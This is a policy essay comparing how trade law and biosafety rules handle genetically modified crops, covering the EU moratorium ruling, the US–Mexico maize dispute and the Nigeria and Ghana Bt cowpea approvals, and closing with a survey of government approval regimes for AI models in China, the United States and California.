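Suppose a ministry refuses a Bt maize because nobody has studied its effect on a local butterfly. Under the Protocol, it can cite the lack of certainty and need do nothing more until the exporter asks for a review. Under Article 5.7, it can maintain the refusal only if the missing evidence prevents a proper assessment, and it must then try to get that evidence, perhaps by asking the company for a season of field data.

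The law is less clear when a ministry was entitled to act provisionally but never looked for the data. Lang (2008) argues that the ministry's breach is then its failure to do research, so a tribunal should order the research and leave the restriction in place. This reading would suit poor countries because they could correct the breach without first lifting the restriction.

### The ruling on Europe's moratorium

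The WTO has ruled on modified crops only once, in EC-Biotech. In June 1999 five European governments declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. The EU approved none for the next four years. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in May 2003, and the panel reported in September 2006.

The complainants challenged the general halt, the delays to 27 products, and nine bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. The panel found that the general halt had caused undue delay and that 24 of the 27 products had been unduly delayed. It considered the reason for a delay more important than its length. Europe had argued that its existing law was inadequate and that it was preparing a better one, but the panel did not accept this as a reason to stop deciding applications.

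The panel rejected the nine national bans for a different reason. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and found no grounds for a ban. The panel concluded that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply, and that the bans were not based on one, so they breached Article 5.1.

The panel did not decide whether genetically modified food is safe, or whether Europe may require approval before sale. It also ruled more narrowly on the general halt in approvals than the complainants wanted. It treated the halt as a way of running the approval procedure, so Article 5.1's requirement for a risk assessment did not apply. Europe had to reach decisions, but it could have refused approval where risk assessments supported refusal.

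Europe had asked the panel to read the trade rules in light of the Cartagena Protocol. Under the Vienna Convention, which sets out how to interpret treaties, interpreters must take account of other international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean every member of the WTO. None of the three complainants had joined the Protocol, so the panel held that it did not have to consider it. The panel also declined to say whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law.

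On this reading, a single WTO member that has not joined the Protocol can keep it out of every WTO case, even one between two countries that have joined. A study group of the UN's International Law Commission criticised the interpretation in 2006 because hardly any environmental treaty could meet the requirement that every WTO member join. Europe did not appeal, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the point, and a later panel could decide differently.

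### A native crop and two decrees

People in what is now southern Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago. Mexican farmers still grow dozens of native varieties, saving and exchanging the seed, and wild relatives grow near the fields. Breeders everywhere use these plants as a source of new traits. If an inserted gene spread through them, it would be very hard to remove.

In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* that they had found modified DNA in native maize from Oaxaca, where nobody had permission to plant modified varieties. The journal later said the evidence had not justified publication. Later surveys disagreed. One found no modified DNA, and another confirmed inserted genes in some samples. In 2013 a federal judge suspended planting permits for modified maize at the request of a group that included farmers and scientists.

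Food and feed were a separate matter. Mexico grows enough white maize for its tortillas but imports yellow maize, mostly genetically modified, for livestock and industry. It is the largest export market for American maize. In 2024 it bought $5.6 billion worth, according to the US Trade Representative's statement *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

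President Andrés Manuel López Obrador signed a decree on 31 December 2020 that would have ended the use of genetically modified maize in the Mexican diet by the end of January 2024. The decree did not specify whether this included animal feed, which worried American exporters. A second decree replaced it in February 2023, banning modified maize from dough and tortillas immediately and requiring officials to replace it gradually in feed and processed food, with no deadline.

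| Use of modified maize | 2020 decree | 2023 decree | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | No permits | No permits | Constitution forbids it |
| Dough and tortillas | Phase-out by January 2024 | Immediate ban | Allowed, subject to evaluation |
| Feed and processed food | Unclear | Gradual replacement, no date | Allowed, subject to evaluation |

The United States asked for formal talks in June 2023 and for a panel that August. It challenged the tortilla ban and the instruction to replace modified maize in other products, but not the ban on planting. The tortilla ban affected only a small part of American sales, since most of the exported maize was yellow, but the replacement instruction threatened the rest.

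### Mexico's evidence and the panel's findings

Mexico argued that its people eat far more maize than Americans do, much of it as lightly processed dough, so foreign safety reviews did not reflect their exposure. Its science council compiled a large dossier of published studies on Bt proteins, residues of the weedkiller glyphosate, and the spread of inserted genes into native maize. Mexico also argued that the measures protected Indigenous peoples, whose farming and culture depend on native maize.

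The United States replied that regulators in many countries had reviewed these crops over decades. Mexico's own health regulator, Cofepris, had authorised dozens of types of modified maize for food since the 1990s. Mexico could have reviewed those authorisations and withdrawn any that no longer looked sound, but it issued a general ban without that review.

The three panellists upheld all seven American claims in their report of 20 December 2024 (Reuters, *US wins Mexico GM corn dispute case*, 2024; USTR, *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Biotech Corn*, 2024). Six claims came under the agreement's sanitary chapter. The panel found that Mexico had not based the measures on international standards or on a suitable risk assessment, and had not given other countries the chance to comment on one. It also found that the measures lacked a basis in scientific principles and restricted trade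 more than Mexico's aims required. On the seventh claim, it found that the tortilla ban broke Mexico's promise not to prohibit imports.

A risk assessment must estimate how much of a particular product people eat, compare that with the dose that causes harm, and explain why the conclusion supports the restriction. A dossier of studies does not do this on its own, even if every study is sound. Mexico's dossier showed that some scientists had concerns, but it did not work through these steps for the maize Mexico was importing. Europe's hormone studies had failed for much the same reason.

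The argument about protecting native maize was stronger, but the measures were poorly matched to that risk. Imported maize can spread its genes only if somebody plants the kernels or they sprout after a spill. Most of the kernels entering Mexico were yellow feed maize, which the tortilla ban did not stop. Requiring grain to be milled near the port, as several of Zambia's neighbours did with food aid, would have addressed the risk more directly. Mexico's planting ban also addressed it, and the United States did not challenge that ban.

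The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico address them through a proper risk assessment and talks with its two trading partners.

### Repeal, a constitutional ban and the 2026 review

Mexico had 45 days to comply, according to Opportimes, a Mexican trade news site. The Economy Ministry said it disagreed with the panel and considered the measures consistent with Mexico's duties on public health and Indigenous rights. It said it would respect the ruling because Mexico had used the same dispute system to win a case about car parts. In early February 2025 the government declared the restrictions on food and feed without effect.

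President Claudia Sheinbaum, who had taken office in October 2024, then moved the planting ban into the constitution. The amendment, which took effect in March 2025, describes maize as an element of national identity and requires farmers to grow it without genetic modification by techniques that cross natural barriers to reproduction. All other uses of modified maize must be evaluated to ensure that they do not threaten biosafety, health or Mexico's "biocultural" heritage.

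The planting ban is now much harder to repeal than a decree. It is also absolute, which rules out the case-by-case assessment that the Protocol and trade law both expect, and a future complaint could challenge it on that ground. But seed exporters would have less to gain from such a case than grain exporters had in 2023, and Mexico could offer much better evidence about native maize than it had about tortillas.

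The evaluation of food and feed imports depends on laws and regulators' decisions that Washington can still try to influence. Xinhua's *Mexico in talks with U.S. on trilateral free trade agreement* (2026) reports that the United States declined on 1 July 2026 to extend the trade agreement for another 16 years. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year. Analysts at the bank BBVA, cited in Forbes México's *Revisiones anuales del TMEC* (2026), expect Washington to use the reviews to keep its partners uncertain and win concessions, such as stricter rules on where goods are made.

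Press accounts of the talks concentrate on tariffs and these origin rules, and maize has not been prominent. But Mexican farm groups feared that the United States would push to cut its farm trade deficit and tighten plant-health measures, according to Forbes México's *Productores alertan por crisis en campo mexicano ante la revisión anual* (2026). Mexico also has a lot to lose. Its economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, said in July that more than 80 per cent of Mexican exports meet the origin rules and would stay exempt from new American tariff provisions (Xinhua's *Mexico reports progress in trilateral trade pact review* (2026)).

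*Mexico Says USMCA Trade Pact Lasts 10 Years* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that by October Mexico's government was presenting the outcome as ten more years of the agreement. Canada's experience was a warning of how expensive a dispute could become, as the United States was taxing about 20 billion dollars of Canadian goods at 50 per cent, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026). A Mexican official who evaluates a modified maize has to consider these trade risks as well as the legal ones.

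### Threats that never reached a ruling

Trade law has more influence than a count of rulings suggests, because a government can give way before anyone files a complaint. Sri Lanka announced a ban on genetically modified food imports that was to start in May 2001. It first delayed the start to September, after objections that exporters needed more notice. That was an ordinary objection, since the WTO agreement requires a reasonable interval before new rules take effect, except in urgent cases. The government then postponed the ban indefinitely, under pressure from the United States and the threat of a WTO case.

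Nobody can know whether Sri Lanka would have lost, but a ban on all modified foods without assessing any of them would have been hard to defend under Article 5.1. The threat worked without a hearing, and a small ministry would have struggled to pay for the lawyers and scientists a hearing required. Sri Lanka later chose a rule that was easier to justify, and since 2007 its regulations have required importers to get approval for modified food and to label it.

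Egypt came under pressure to support the complaint against Europe. In May 2003 American officials announced that Egypt would join the case, but it withdrew within weeks. The United States then shelved talks on a free trade agreement with Egypt, and press reports at the time linked that decision to Egypt's withdrawal.

Yet Zambia and Kenya kept sweeping bans for years, and no government brought a WTO case against either. Their markets were probably too small to justify the expense, whereas Mexico was the biggest buyer of American maize. A poor country with a small market may therefore have more freedom in practice than the text of the agreement suggests, though it remains exposed to pressure through aid, loans and trade preferences.

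### When approval dates do not match

Large importers can also keep farmers in other countries from growing a crop by taking longer to approve it. The Argentine company Bioceres and a French partner developed HB4, a drought-tolerant wheat that carries a sunflower gene. Argentina approved it in October 2020 on condition that nobody sold it until Brazil, which buys close to half of Argentina's wheat exports, allowed it in. Brazil approved flour made from the wheat in November 2021, and Argentina lifted the condition in May 2022.

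The condition delayed commercial sales by 19 months. Argentine grain traders still objected in 2022, because most other buyers had not approved the wheat and a port could reject an ordinary cargo that contained a small amount of it. A drought-tolerant soybean from the same programme was delayed longer. Argentina approved it in 2015 on the condition that China also approve it, which China did in 2022.

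The United States had no such condition when the seed company Syngenta began selling an insect-resistant maize there for the 2011 season, before China had approved it. In late 2013 China began rejecting shipments that contained it. Prices fell, farmers sued, and Syngenta agreed to pay about 1.5 billion dollars, although American regulators had approved the seed and nobody had shown it was unsafe.

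These delays protect exporters' sales but harm farmers who would have used the seed. Argentina had a severe drought in the 2022–23 season, soon after the wheat became legal to sell, when few farmers had it. The rule against undue delay could in theory help, but an exporter that depends on one buyer has good reason not to sue it. Argentina waited for Brazil and China to approve the wheat.

### Does trade law empty the precaution clause?

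Critics of the trade rules argue that they make the precaution clause almost useless. The Protocol allows refusal when scientists are uncertain about the extent of possible harm, but trade law allows a restriction under Article 5.7 only when there is too little evidence to assess the risk at all. An importing country can rarely claim this, because a company that wants approval will have submitted a dossier and other regulators will usually have reviewed it. The country must then meet Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment that supports the refusal, even if real doubts remain. Because the panels have refused to apply the Protocol, the country cannot rely on its broader standard instead.

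Defenders of the rules reply that the Protocol itself requires a risk assessment before a decision on seed. A country that follows Article 15 and Annex III of the Protocol has already done most of what Article 5.1 requires. It can choose a very low level of acceptable risk, rely on a respected minority of scientists, and restrict a crop for reasons that apply only in its own fields. On this view, Mexico and Europe lost because they skipped the risk assessment, and both could have kept some restrictions if they had done it.

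The reply is convincing for bans like Kenya's, which rested on one rat study that a journal later retracted. A duty to look for evidence and reconsider within a reasonable time would have made the government reopen the question, which Kenyan farmers and consumers needed anyway.

The critics are right about the cases in between, where a careful regulator has assessed a crop and still cannot say whether a rare or slow harm will occur. The Protocol lets the regulator refuse the crop on the grounds that the remaining uncertainty is too great. Under the trade rules, it must express that uncertainty as a finding about risk, and a panel of trade specialists may later judge the finding too weak. No tribunal has yet ruled on a refusal of this kind, because the European and Mexican measures both had more basic defects. The clause has therefore lost much of its value as a reason to stop assessing a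 crop, but a government that has completed its assessment may still be able to rely on it.

### Whether a low-capacity state can supply an assessment

The WTO agreement has several provisions for poorer members, most of them weak. Rich members "agree to facilitate" technical help. Members must "take account of" the special needs of developing countries in applying their own measures. Argentina cited this duty against Europe in EC-Biotech, without success. Developing countries had two extra years after 1995 to comply, and the least developed had five. A committee can still grant temporary exceptions on request.

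Permission to rely on others' work is more useful. A ministry with two biologists can adopt a foreign assessment, and the Protocol lets it require the exporter to carry out and pay for one. This is enough to approve a crop, but refusing one is harder because the foreign reviews and the exporter's file will nearly always favour approval, and the ministry needs someone qualified to explain where they fall short.

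One toxicologist could do some of that work in an afternoon, such as assessing Mexico's claim that heavy maize eaters face a higher dose. MON 810, the insect-resistant maize that Kenya also assessed, has at most about 0.4 micrograms of Bt protein per gram of grain. A person who weighs 60 kilograms and eats 350 grams of maize a day, roughly the Mexican average, would take in at most about 140 micrograms, or 2.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Monsanto gave mice a single dose of the protein at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, about 1.7 million times more, without seeing harm. The calculation would also show which data to request next, since a single-dose test doesn't measure the effects of years of exposure or of weedkiller residues.

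Ecological risks cost more to assess because they depend on local conditions. Measuring whether a crop's pollen will reach native varieties, or its toxin will harm useful insects, takes at least a season in the country's own fields. Many regulators have only a handful of trained risk assessors, who would have to design the field trial while handling every other application. Mexico had far more scientists, but it lost its trade dispute because its government decided on the ban before anyone had assessed the risks. A smaller state could avoid that mistake, but it would still need the exporter, a donor or a neighbour to pay for the field trial.

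## Shared assessment of modified cowpea in Nigeria and Ghana

Donors paid for field trials of an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria and Ghana, and the two countries shared much of the resulting data. Nigeria approved the crop in 2019 and Ghana in 2022. It was the first genetically modified food crop that either country had approved for its farmers.

### A bean from public institutes

About 200 million Africans eat cowpeas, also called black-eyed peas. The crop's main pest is the Maruca pod borer, a caterpillar that destroys 20 to 80 per cent of the harvest. *The evolution of media reportage on GMOs in Ghana* reports that Ghanaian farmers often spray up to eight times in the crop's 12-week life.

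The AATF, the Nairobi non-profit that also backs Kenya's Bt maize, coordinated the development of a resistant cowpea. Its partners included Australia's national research agency, the Danforth Plant Science Center in the United States, and public institutes in Nigeria, Ghana and Burkina Faso. *Genetically modified crops in Africa*, a recent review, lists USAID and the Rockefeller Foundation among the other organisations involved. Monsanto gave the Bt gene, cry1Ab, royalty-free. The Savanna Agricultural Research Institute (SARI) owns the Ghanaian varieties, and farmers are allowed to save the seed.

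Nigeria began confined field trials in 2009, on small plots under rules that keep pollen and seed from escaping. According to the Danforth Center's *Improving food security through innovation*, the center led the preparation of the Nigerian application, which was submitted in November 2018. The National Biosafety Management Agency granted a permit less than three months later, on 22 January 2019. In December 2019, a separate committee registered the first variety, SAMPEA 20-T, for sale.

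Ghana took longer to reach a decision, partly because it adopted the regulations implementing its 2011 biosafety law only in 2019. The National Biosafety Authority announced SARI's application on 18 February 2022, allowed 60 days for comments and approved the plant on 30 June, 132 days after the announcement. Ghanaian rules allow 90 to 180 days. The crop then needed approval from the Food and Drugs Authority and from the committee that registers new varieties, according to Adams & Adams' *National Biosafety Authority approves genetically modified (GM) crop in Ghana*. Registration required two seasons of trials in farmers' fields. The Ghanaian variety is called Songotra T.

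### Which data travelled

Reliance means accepting another country's assessment or data in place of repeating the work. Garcia-Alonso, Hendley and colleagues (2014), in *Transportability of confined field trial data for environmental risk assessment*, set four conditions for doing this with field trials:

1. The foreign trial meets the local regulator's minimum standards.
2. The climate and farming conditions at the foreign site are relevant to the places where farmers will grow the crop.
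3. Someone gives the regulator an evidence-based reason to accept the data.
4. The regulator has a scientific way to decide whether the data are enough or more trials are needed.

Their framework deals mainly with the first three. They accept that local trials will probably be needed if laboratory tests suggest harm to useful insects, or if the new trait would let a crop grow outside its usual range. The group included a Monsanto scientist and government scientists from Paraguay, Switzerland and the United States. Seed companies would save money under the scheme, but so would public institutes and small regulators.

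The National Biosafety Authority's *Decision Document for Environmental Release and Placing on the Market* (2022) shows how much Ghana's approval relied on evidence from other countries.

| Question | Evidence the board accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new DNA stable? | One copy, inherited through ten generations | Laboratory work on the original modified plant |
| Is the new protein toxic? | High single doses in mice, artificial digestion, comparison with known toxins and allergens | Tests of the isolated protein |
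| Is the bean as nutritious as before? | Nutrients in grain, leaves and fodder | Four sites across Ghana and Nigeria |
| Does the plant grow normally? | Germination, flowering, pods and insect damage | Trials in Nigeria (2014 and 2015) and Ghana (2016) |
| Does it harm other insects? | Existing studies of Cry1Ab | Earlier research on the protein |

As with Bt eggplant, the DNA and protein results apply in any country. Nigeria and Ghana could share the nutrient and growth data because they grow cowpeas in similar conditions and their scientists worked on the same project. The trials found no consistent difference between the modified plant and its unmodified parent, apart from borer damage.

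Ghana used Nigerian data, but each country made its own decision. In Nigeria, two committees advised the agency, and its director-general signed the permit. In Ghana, a technical committee wrote a risk assessment, the board reviewed it, and the chairman and chief executive signed. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *AAT-7Ø9AA-4* lists a separate risk assessment from each country. Using Nigerian data saved SARI the cost of two more seasons of trials, but Ghana still needed people who could evaluate the file.

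Ghana had relied on a neighbour's trials before. In 2012 it let scientists skip confined trials of Bt cotton because Burkina Faso had already run them (Komen, Tripathi and colleagues, 2020, *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*). Ghana halted its own Bt cotton trials in 2016, after Burkina Faso gave up Bt cotton. Nigeria also accepted foreign data for its Bt cotton, which it approved in 2018.

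### Gaps that travel with the data

If shared evidence leaves a question open, every country that relies on it has the same gap in its assessment. The most detailed criticism comes from Testbiotech, a German institute that opposed the Nigerian permit. In *Deficiencies in the Risk Assessment of Genetically Engineered Bt Cowpea*, Miyazaki and Bauer-Panskus (2022) complained that Nigeria's advisory committee accepted the file without asking for more data, and that the applicants had treated some data as confidential.

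The critics' best point on food safety concerns the cowpea's protease inhibitors, natural substances that slow the digestion of proteins. Several laboratory studies have found that such inhibitors make Bt toxins more potent against insects. The applicants tested the Bt protein on its own and did not feed the whole bean to animals. Ghana's board decided five months after the criticism appeared and also relied on tests of the isolated protein.

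The likely doses are small. Ghana's file includes an exposure estimate, which Mexico's maize dossier lacked. It assumes that people eat up to 0.812 grams of cowpea a day per kilogram of body weight, or about 49 grams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. This gives at most 2.4 micrograms of the Bt protein per kilogram, almost the same as the estimate for Mexican maize eaters, so the margin below the dose that mice survived is about as wide. The intake figure comes from national supply, so families who eat beans daily may well eat more, but even ten times as much would be far below that dose. Cooking also partly disables both the inhibitors and the Bt protein. A feeding study with raw and cooked beans would remove more of the doubt, and since its results would apply in any country, the countries could have shared the cost.

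The ecological objections are harder to dismiss. Then and colleagues found no targeted test on any Nigerian species except the pod borer, although many insects feed on cowpea or pollinate it. The applicants instead cited studies from other continents. Those studies help predict which kinds of insect the toxin can kill, but they did not test the modified cowpea or the insects that live around it.

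Ghana's board also concluded that the risk of genes reaching wild relatives was negligible. It cited crossing rates between cultivated plants of under 1 per cent, even in neighbouring rows, and the lack of any report of cowpea crossing naturally with other species. But the nearest wild relative is a form of the same species. It grows in Nigeria and many other West African countries, and it crosses readily with the crop. An expert panel that Then and colleagues describe as close to the industry had judged such crossing likely. The main question is therefore whether protection from the pod borer would help wild cowpea spread. The Nigerian applicants conceded that it might where the borer is common and keeps competing plants down, but they did no crosses with wild plants to test this.

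As with Burkina Faso's cotton, results from one variety may not hold for another. Then and colleagues report that the two cowpea varieties in the Nigerian file contained different amounts of Bt protein, with clear differences in the flowers and pods. Too little protein could let some borers survive and breed resistance. Yet Ghana's approval automatically covers later varieties bred from the original plant, provided breeders add no other modified trait and the new plants are otherwise similar to ordinary cowpea. Variety trials would show a poor harvest, but they may not measure the protein.

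The two countries also set different terms for reviewing their approvals. Nigeria's permit ran for less than four years, to the end of 2022. The National Biosafety Management Agency's *Decision Document for a permit for the Commercial release* (2019) requires labels, regular reports and a method for detecting the plant. Growers with up to 50 hectares must also keep 5 per cent of the plot "under afforestation", probably a mistake for a refuge of ordinary cowpea. Ghana's approval lasts ten years, and later renewals will be administrative. Ghana's board set no refuge size because nobody knew how common resistance genes were among the borers. It expected small, mixed farms to slow resistance, but acknowledged that resistance might eventually develop.

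### Objections and a nine-year lawsuit in Ghana

The Ghanaian authority received 2,043 signatures on the application, of which 2,041 were in favour and two, from organisations, were against. More than three quarters of the signatures came on 19 group letters, so the total is a better measure of how well supporters organised than of public opinion.

The Centre for Climate Change and Food Security (2022), a Ghanaian group that took part in the consultation, said it could not judge the application. It wrote to the authority in August that it had asked for the risk assessment information and been refused. It said it had asked only for material on health and the environment, which the Biosafety Act allows the public to see. The authority's decision mentions responses to comments on its website, but these do not replace the study itself. If the group's account is right, Ghana's consultation had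 the same weakness as Kenya's, where the government withheld its task force report.

Food Sovereignty Ghana, a campaign group, had already gone to court in 2015 with the Convention People's Party, the Vegetarian Association of Ghana and a farmers' group. They wanted the court to declare that officials had been wrong to let work on modified cowpea and rice begin in 2011, according to MyJoyOnline's *Biosafety Authority welcomes court's dismissal of application seeking injunction*. They also wanted the risk assessments tested openly. Food Sovereignty Ghana cited laboratory work in which the cry1Ab protein damaged human liver cells. Such experiments are weak evidence about food because they put the protein directly on the cells without digesting it first.

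Parts of the case went to the Supreme Court and back. Justice Barbara Tetteh-Charway dismissed it on 24 May 2024, according to ISAAA's *Landmark Ruling as Ghanaian Court Dismisses Suit Challenging GM Products* (2024). She called it a "red herring" because the groups had not shown how their requests related to selling the cowpea. She also found that the authority had not yet released any modified product for sale, according to MyJoyOnline's *High Court dismisses suit against commercialisation of GMOs*. The authority's board had approved the cowpea almost two years earlier. Despite dismissing the case, she told the authority to continue educating the public and to finish its labelling guidelines.

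Under this reasoning, opponents may be too early if they sue before farmers have the seed and too late if they sue afterwards, since farmers can save and exchange it. The suit did little to slow the crop, however. Regulators kept processing it while the case was pending, whereas Kenyan judges did not let regulators do the same for imports.

### Results on farms

Before the release, researchers expected the modified cowpea to yield about 20 per cent more and need only two sprays a season, according to Alliance for Science's *Nigeria clears Bt cowpea for farmers’ use* (2019). The journalist Joseph Opoku Gakpo later reported that Nigerian farmers had quickly bought all the available seed and described less damage and higher profits. In Ghana, the scientist Samuel Amiteye claimed that the crop yielded nearly twice as much and needed about two sprays instead of six or more, according to Dankwah's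 *PBR cowpea safe for farmers, environment* (2026).

The reported yield gains of a fifth and nearly double probably differ because the modified cowpea was compared with fields that had different levels of pest protection. Spraying at flowering and podding can itself double a cowpea harvest, so the gene should raise yields a lot compared with an unprotected field and much less compared with a well-sprayed one. The gene does not directly make the plant yield more, and aphids, thrips and pod-sucking bugs still attack it, so farmers still spray. The evidence for these figures is weaker than the evidence from the randomized eggplant trial in Bangladesh.

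The official economic forecast is just as uncertain. Ghana's board cited an IFPRI estimate that the crop would be worth $18.6 million to the country, with a range from $5.6 million to $125.4 million. The result depends mostly on the assumed yield and on how many farmers buy the seed.

### Regional schemes without joint decisions

A common approval would make sense in West Africa because the beans cross borders. Ghana needs 169,000 tonnes of cowpea a year and grows 57,000. It buys much of the rest from Nigeria, Niger and Burkina Faso. Hundreds of lorries a day leave the Dawanau market in northern Nigeria with cowpea and other grains for the region. A farmer can plant a bean sold as food, so Ghana would have struggled to keep the modified crop out if it had refused approval.

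Rufus Ebegba, then head of Nigeria's agency, told Gakpo that governments were working on a common West African regulation. He said countries without enough expertise could adopt other countries' decisions, which he called "portability". Ghana nonetheless approved the cowpea in 2022 under its own law, and its board made its own findings.

The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a bloc of 21 states, planned a more extensive system. Under a policy its ministers adopted in February 2014, a regional body would assess risks and advise governments, and each government would make the final decision. The plan included a panel of experts and a risk assessment desk, according to ISAAA. COMESA's *Advancing biotechnology for enhanced regional food security* reports that in August 2025 the head of its seed and farm trade agency named Kenya, Malawi, Eswatini, Ethiopia and Sudan as growers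 of modified crops. All five had relied on national decisions. Kenya, Uganda and Zambia have shared food safety assessments in a smaller project run with FAO, which left a regional initiative for the future.

The African Biosafety Network of Expertise, the African Union's biosafety network, pools advice and training. Ghana and Nigeria are among its 11 focus countries. It has helped governments draft laws and handle trials, but it does not decide applications. The Union also has a forum for regulators. Ogoyi, Ebegba and colleagues write in *Evolving conversations and policy considerations on data transportability in Africa* that African countries have shared some trial data but lack a common approach, and that nobody has properly worked out when one country's trials are equivalent to another's.

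The missing technical standard is only part of the reason. Governments that have a biosafety law answer to their own courts and voters for what they approve, and several countries have no such law. Uganda's parliament passed one twice, and the president refused to sign it. Komen and colleagues add that political support often weakens just before a food crop is released, when a joint approval would matter most. Even within one country, food and environment agencies may repeat work that the biosafety regulator has already done. Ghana's environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, was still asking for harmonised biotechnology rules in October 2026. She said in allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) that investors could accept strict rules, but not uncertainty about which institution to approach or how long the process would take.

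### Who paid for the regulators' help

Much of the expertise available to these regulators came from organisations that wanted the crops to succeed. The AATF coordinated the cowpea project and started retreats for biosafety regulators, according to Okwanihe's *AATF Holds Biosafety Retreat For Better Understanding, Regulations, Research*. The African Union's network offered regulators what NEPAD, the Union's development agency, called "seeing-is-believing" study tours, and its director hoped that the work would bring farmers prosperity. *African regulators say the continent has the appropriate legal regime* (Gakpo, 2023) reports that regulators from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Sudan defended their systems at a 2022 United Nations conference, in an event led by ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology.

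Komen and colleagues, several of whom worked for the donor-funded Program for Biosafety Systems, openly welcome "greater emphasis on anticipated benefits rather than risks" in African reviews. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since farmers already spray a lot of insecticide and Ghana's law requires a socioeconomic assessment. But a regulator who learns about both benefits and risks from a crop's sponsors will seldom hear the strongest case against it. Some officials also speak as advocates. Ebegba urged other African governments to show "courage" in approving crops and dismissed the complaint that foreigners were imposing the technology.

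None of this proves that the cowpea approvals were wrong. The scientists who ran the retreats and study tours knew the subject. Without donors (including the Global Environment Facility, which paid for many draft laws), some regulators would have had no training. A better arrangement would pay for training from a fund that no applicant controls and pay one independent scientist to write the case against each application.

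The risk of depending on donors became clearer in 2025, when the United States closed USAID. The agency had funded Ghana's cowpea project through the AATF, according to CSIR's *Genetically modified crops will reduce the cost of production*. The closure did not cancel the approvals or SARI's ownership of the seed, and Ghana was still introducing the crop in April 2026. Work that follows approval, including monitoring borers for resistance and producing certified seed, is more vulnerable to funding cuts because it brings in little money and continues for years. Ghana had already lost its trials of modified rice and sweet potato when funding ran out. In 2025 it approved a confined trial of a newer resistant cowpea, as recorded in the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Decision of an Application from the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research* (2025). Any part of that work that depended on American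 money will need another sponsor.

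## Approval rules for AI and the countries that import it

Ghana and Nigeria could have refused the cowpea, because their laws barred its release until a regulator agreed. Few governments have that power over an AI model. As of December 2026, China requires official clearance before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The United States has no licensing law but has held back models from two companies. Most other governments with rules for advanced AI make developers publish information or report incidents, and can intervene only after a model is released.

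### China's clearance for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice the regulator treats a completed filing as permission to launch, and a service without one cannot lawfully open to the public. The measures set no deadline for the regulator to decide.

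The company seeking approval produces the evidence. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with political content, followed by discrimination, business misconduct and violations of personal rights. It asks for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers mark at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Officials can check these results by typing in their own questions, which takes far less equipment than a toxicology study.

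China's regulator had registered 302 AI services by the end of 2024, so the rule has not stopped a large domestic industry from growing. But it protects only people in China. It exempts developers who do not serve the Chinese public, and approval in Beijing is weak evidence of how a Chinese model will behave for someone who downloads it in Nairobi.

### American approval without a licensing law

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, for a review of up to 30 days that focuses on hacking and national security. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

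Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to halt the release of an AI model. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026), a law firm's account, describes the events. In April the American developer Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public and shared it with a few dozen trusted organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. The department cited reports that people could override the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off access for every foreign national. These included the company's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic could not tell citizens from foreigners, so it switched the model off worldwide. The department restored access for some vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

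On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, himself wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI agreed to its delay, but a competitor had just lost its product in an hour and a half.

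The administration finished its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies therefore cannot look up the standard they have to meet, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials applied it fairly. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the June order as a "standardless export letter" that relied on contested technical facts. The Cartagena Protocol, by contrast, requires an authority that refuses a seed to give reasons.

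A later agreement adds some outside checking. Six companies signed voluntary commitments on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies will hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They will choose and pay these auditors themselves.

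The June order reversed the Cartagena procedure by letting the exporting government decide. Users abroad lost access for 18 days to a tool they relied on, and their own governments had no say. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the harm to its business. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the episode made other governments more eager for AI systems they control and damaged Washington's plan to spread American AI abroad.

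Foreign regulators may also struggle to see models early. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the secret framework bars developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, testers in London or Nairobi would have to wait for the release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework has no effect on open-weight models after release, so it does not help an importing country with a model that people have already copied.

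### Duties to publish and report

| Jurisdiction | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| China | Assess and file a public service before launch | Cyberspace Administration |
| United States, federal | Nothing by law; voluntary review of up to 30 days | Commerce Department, in practice, through export controls |
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Nobody in advance |
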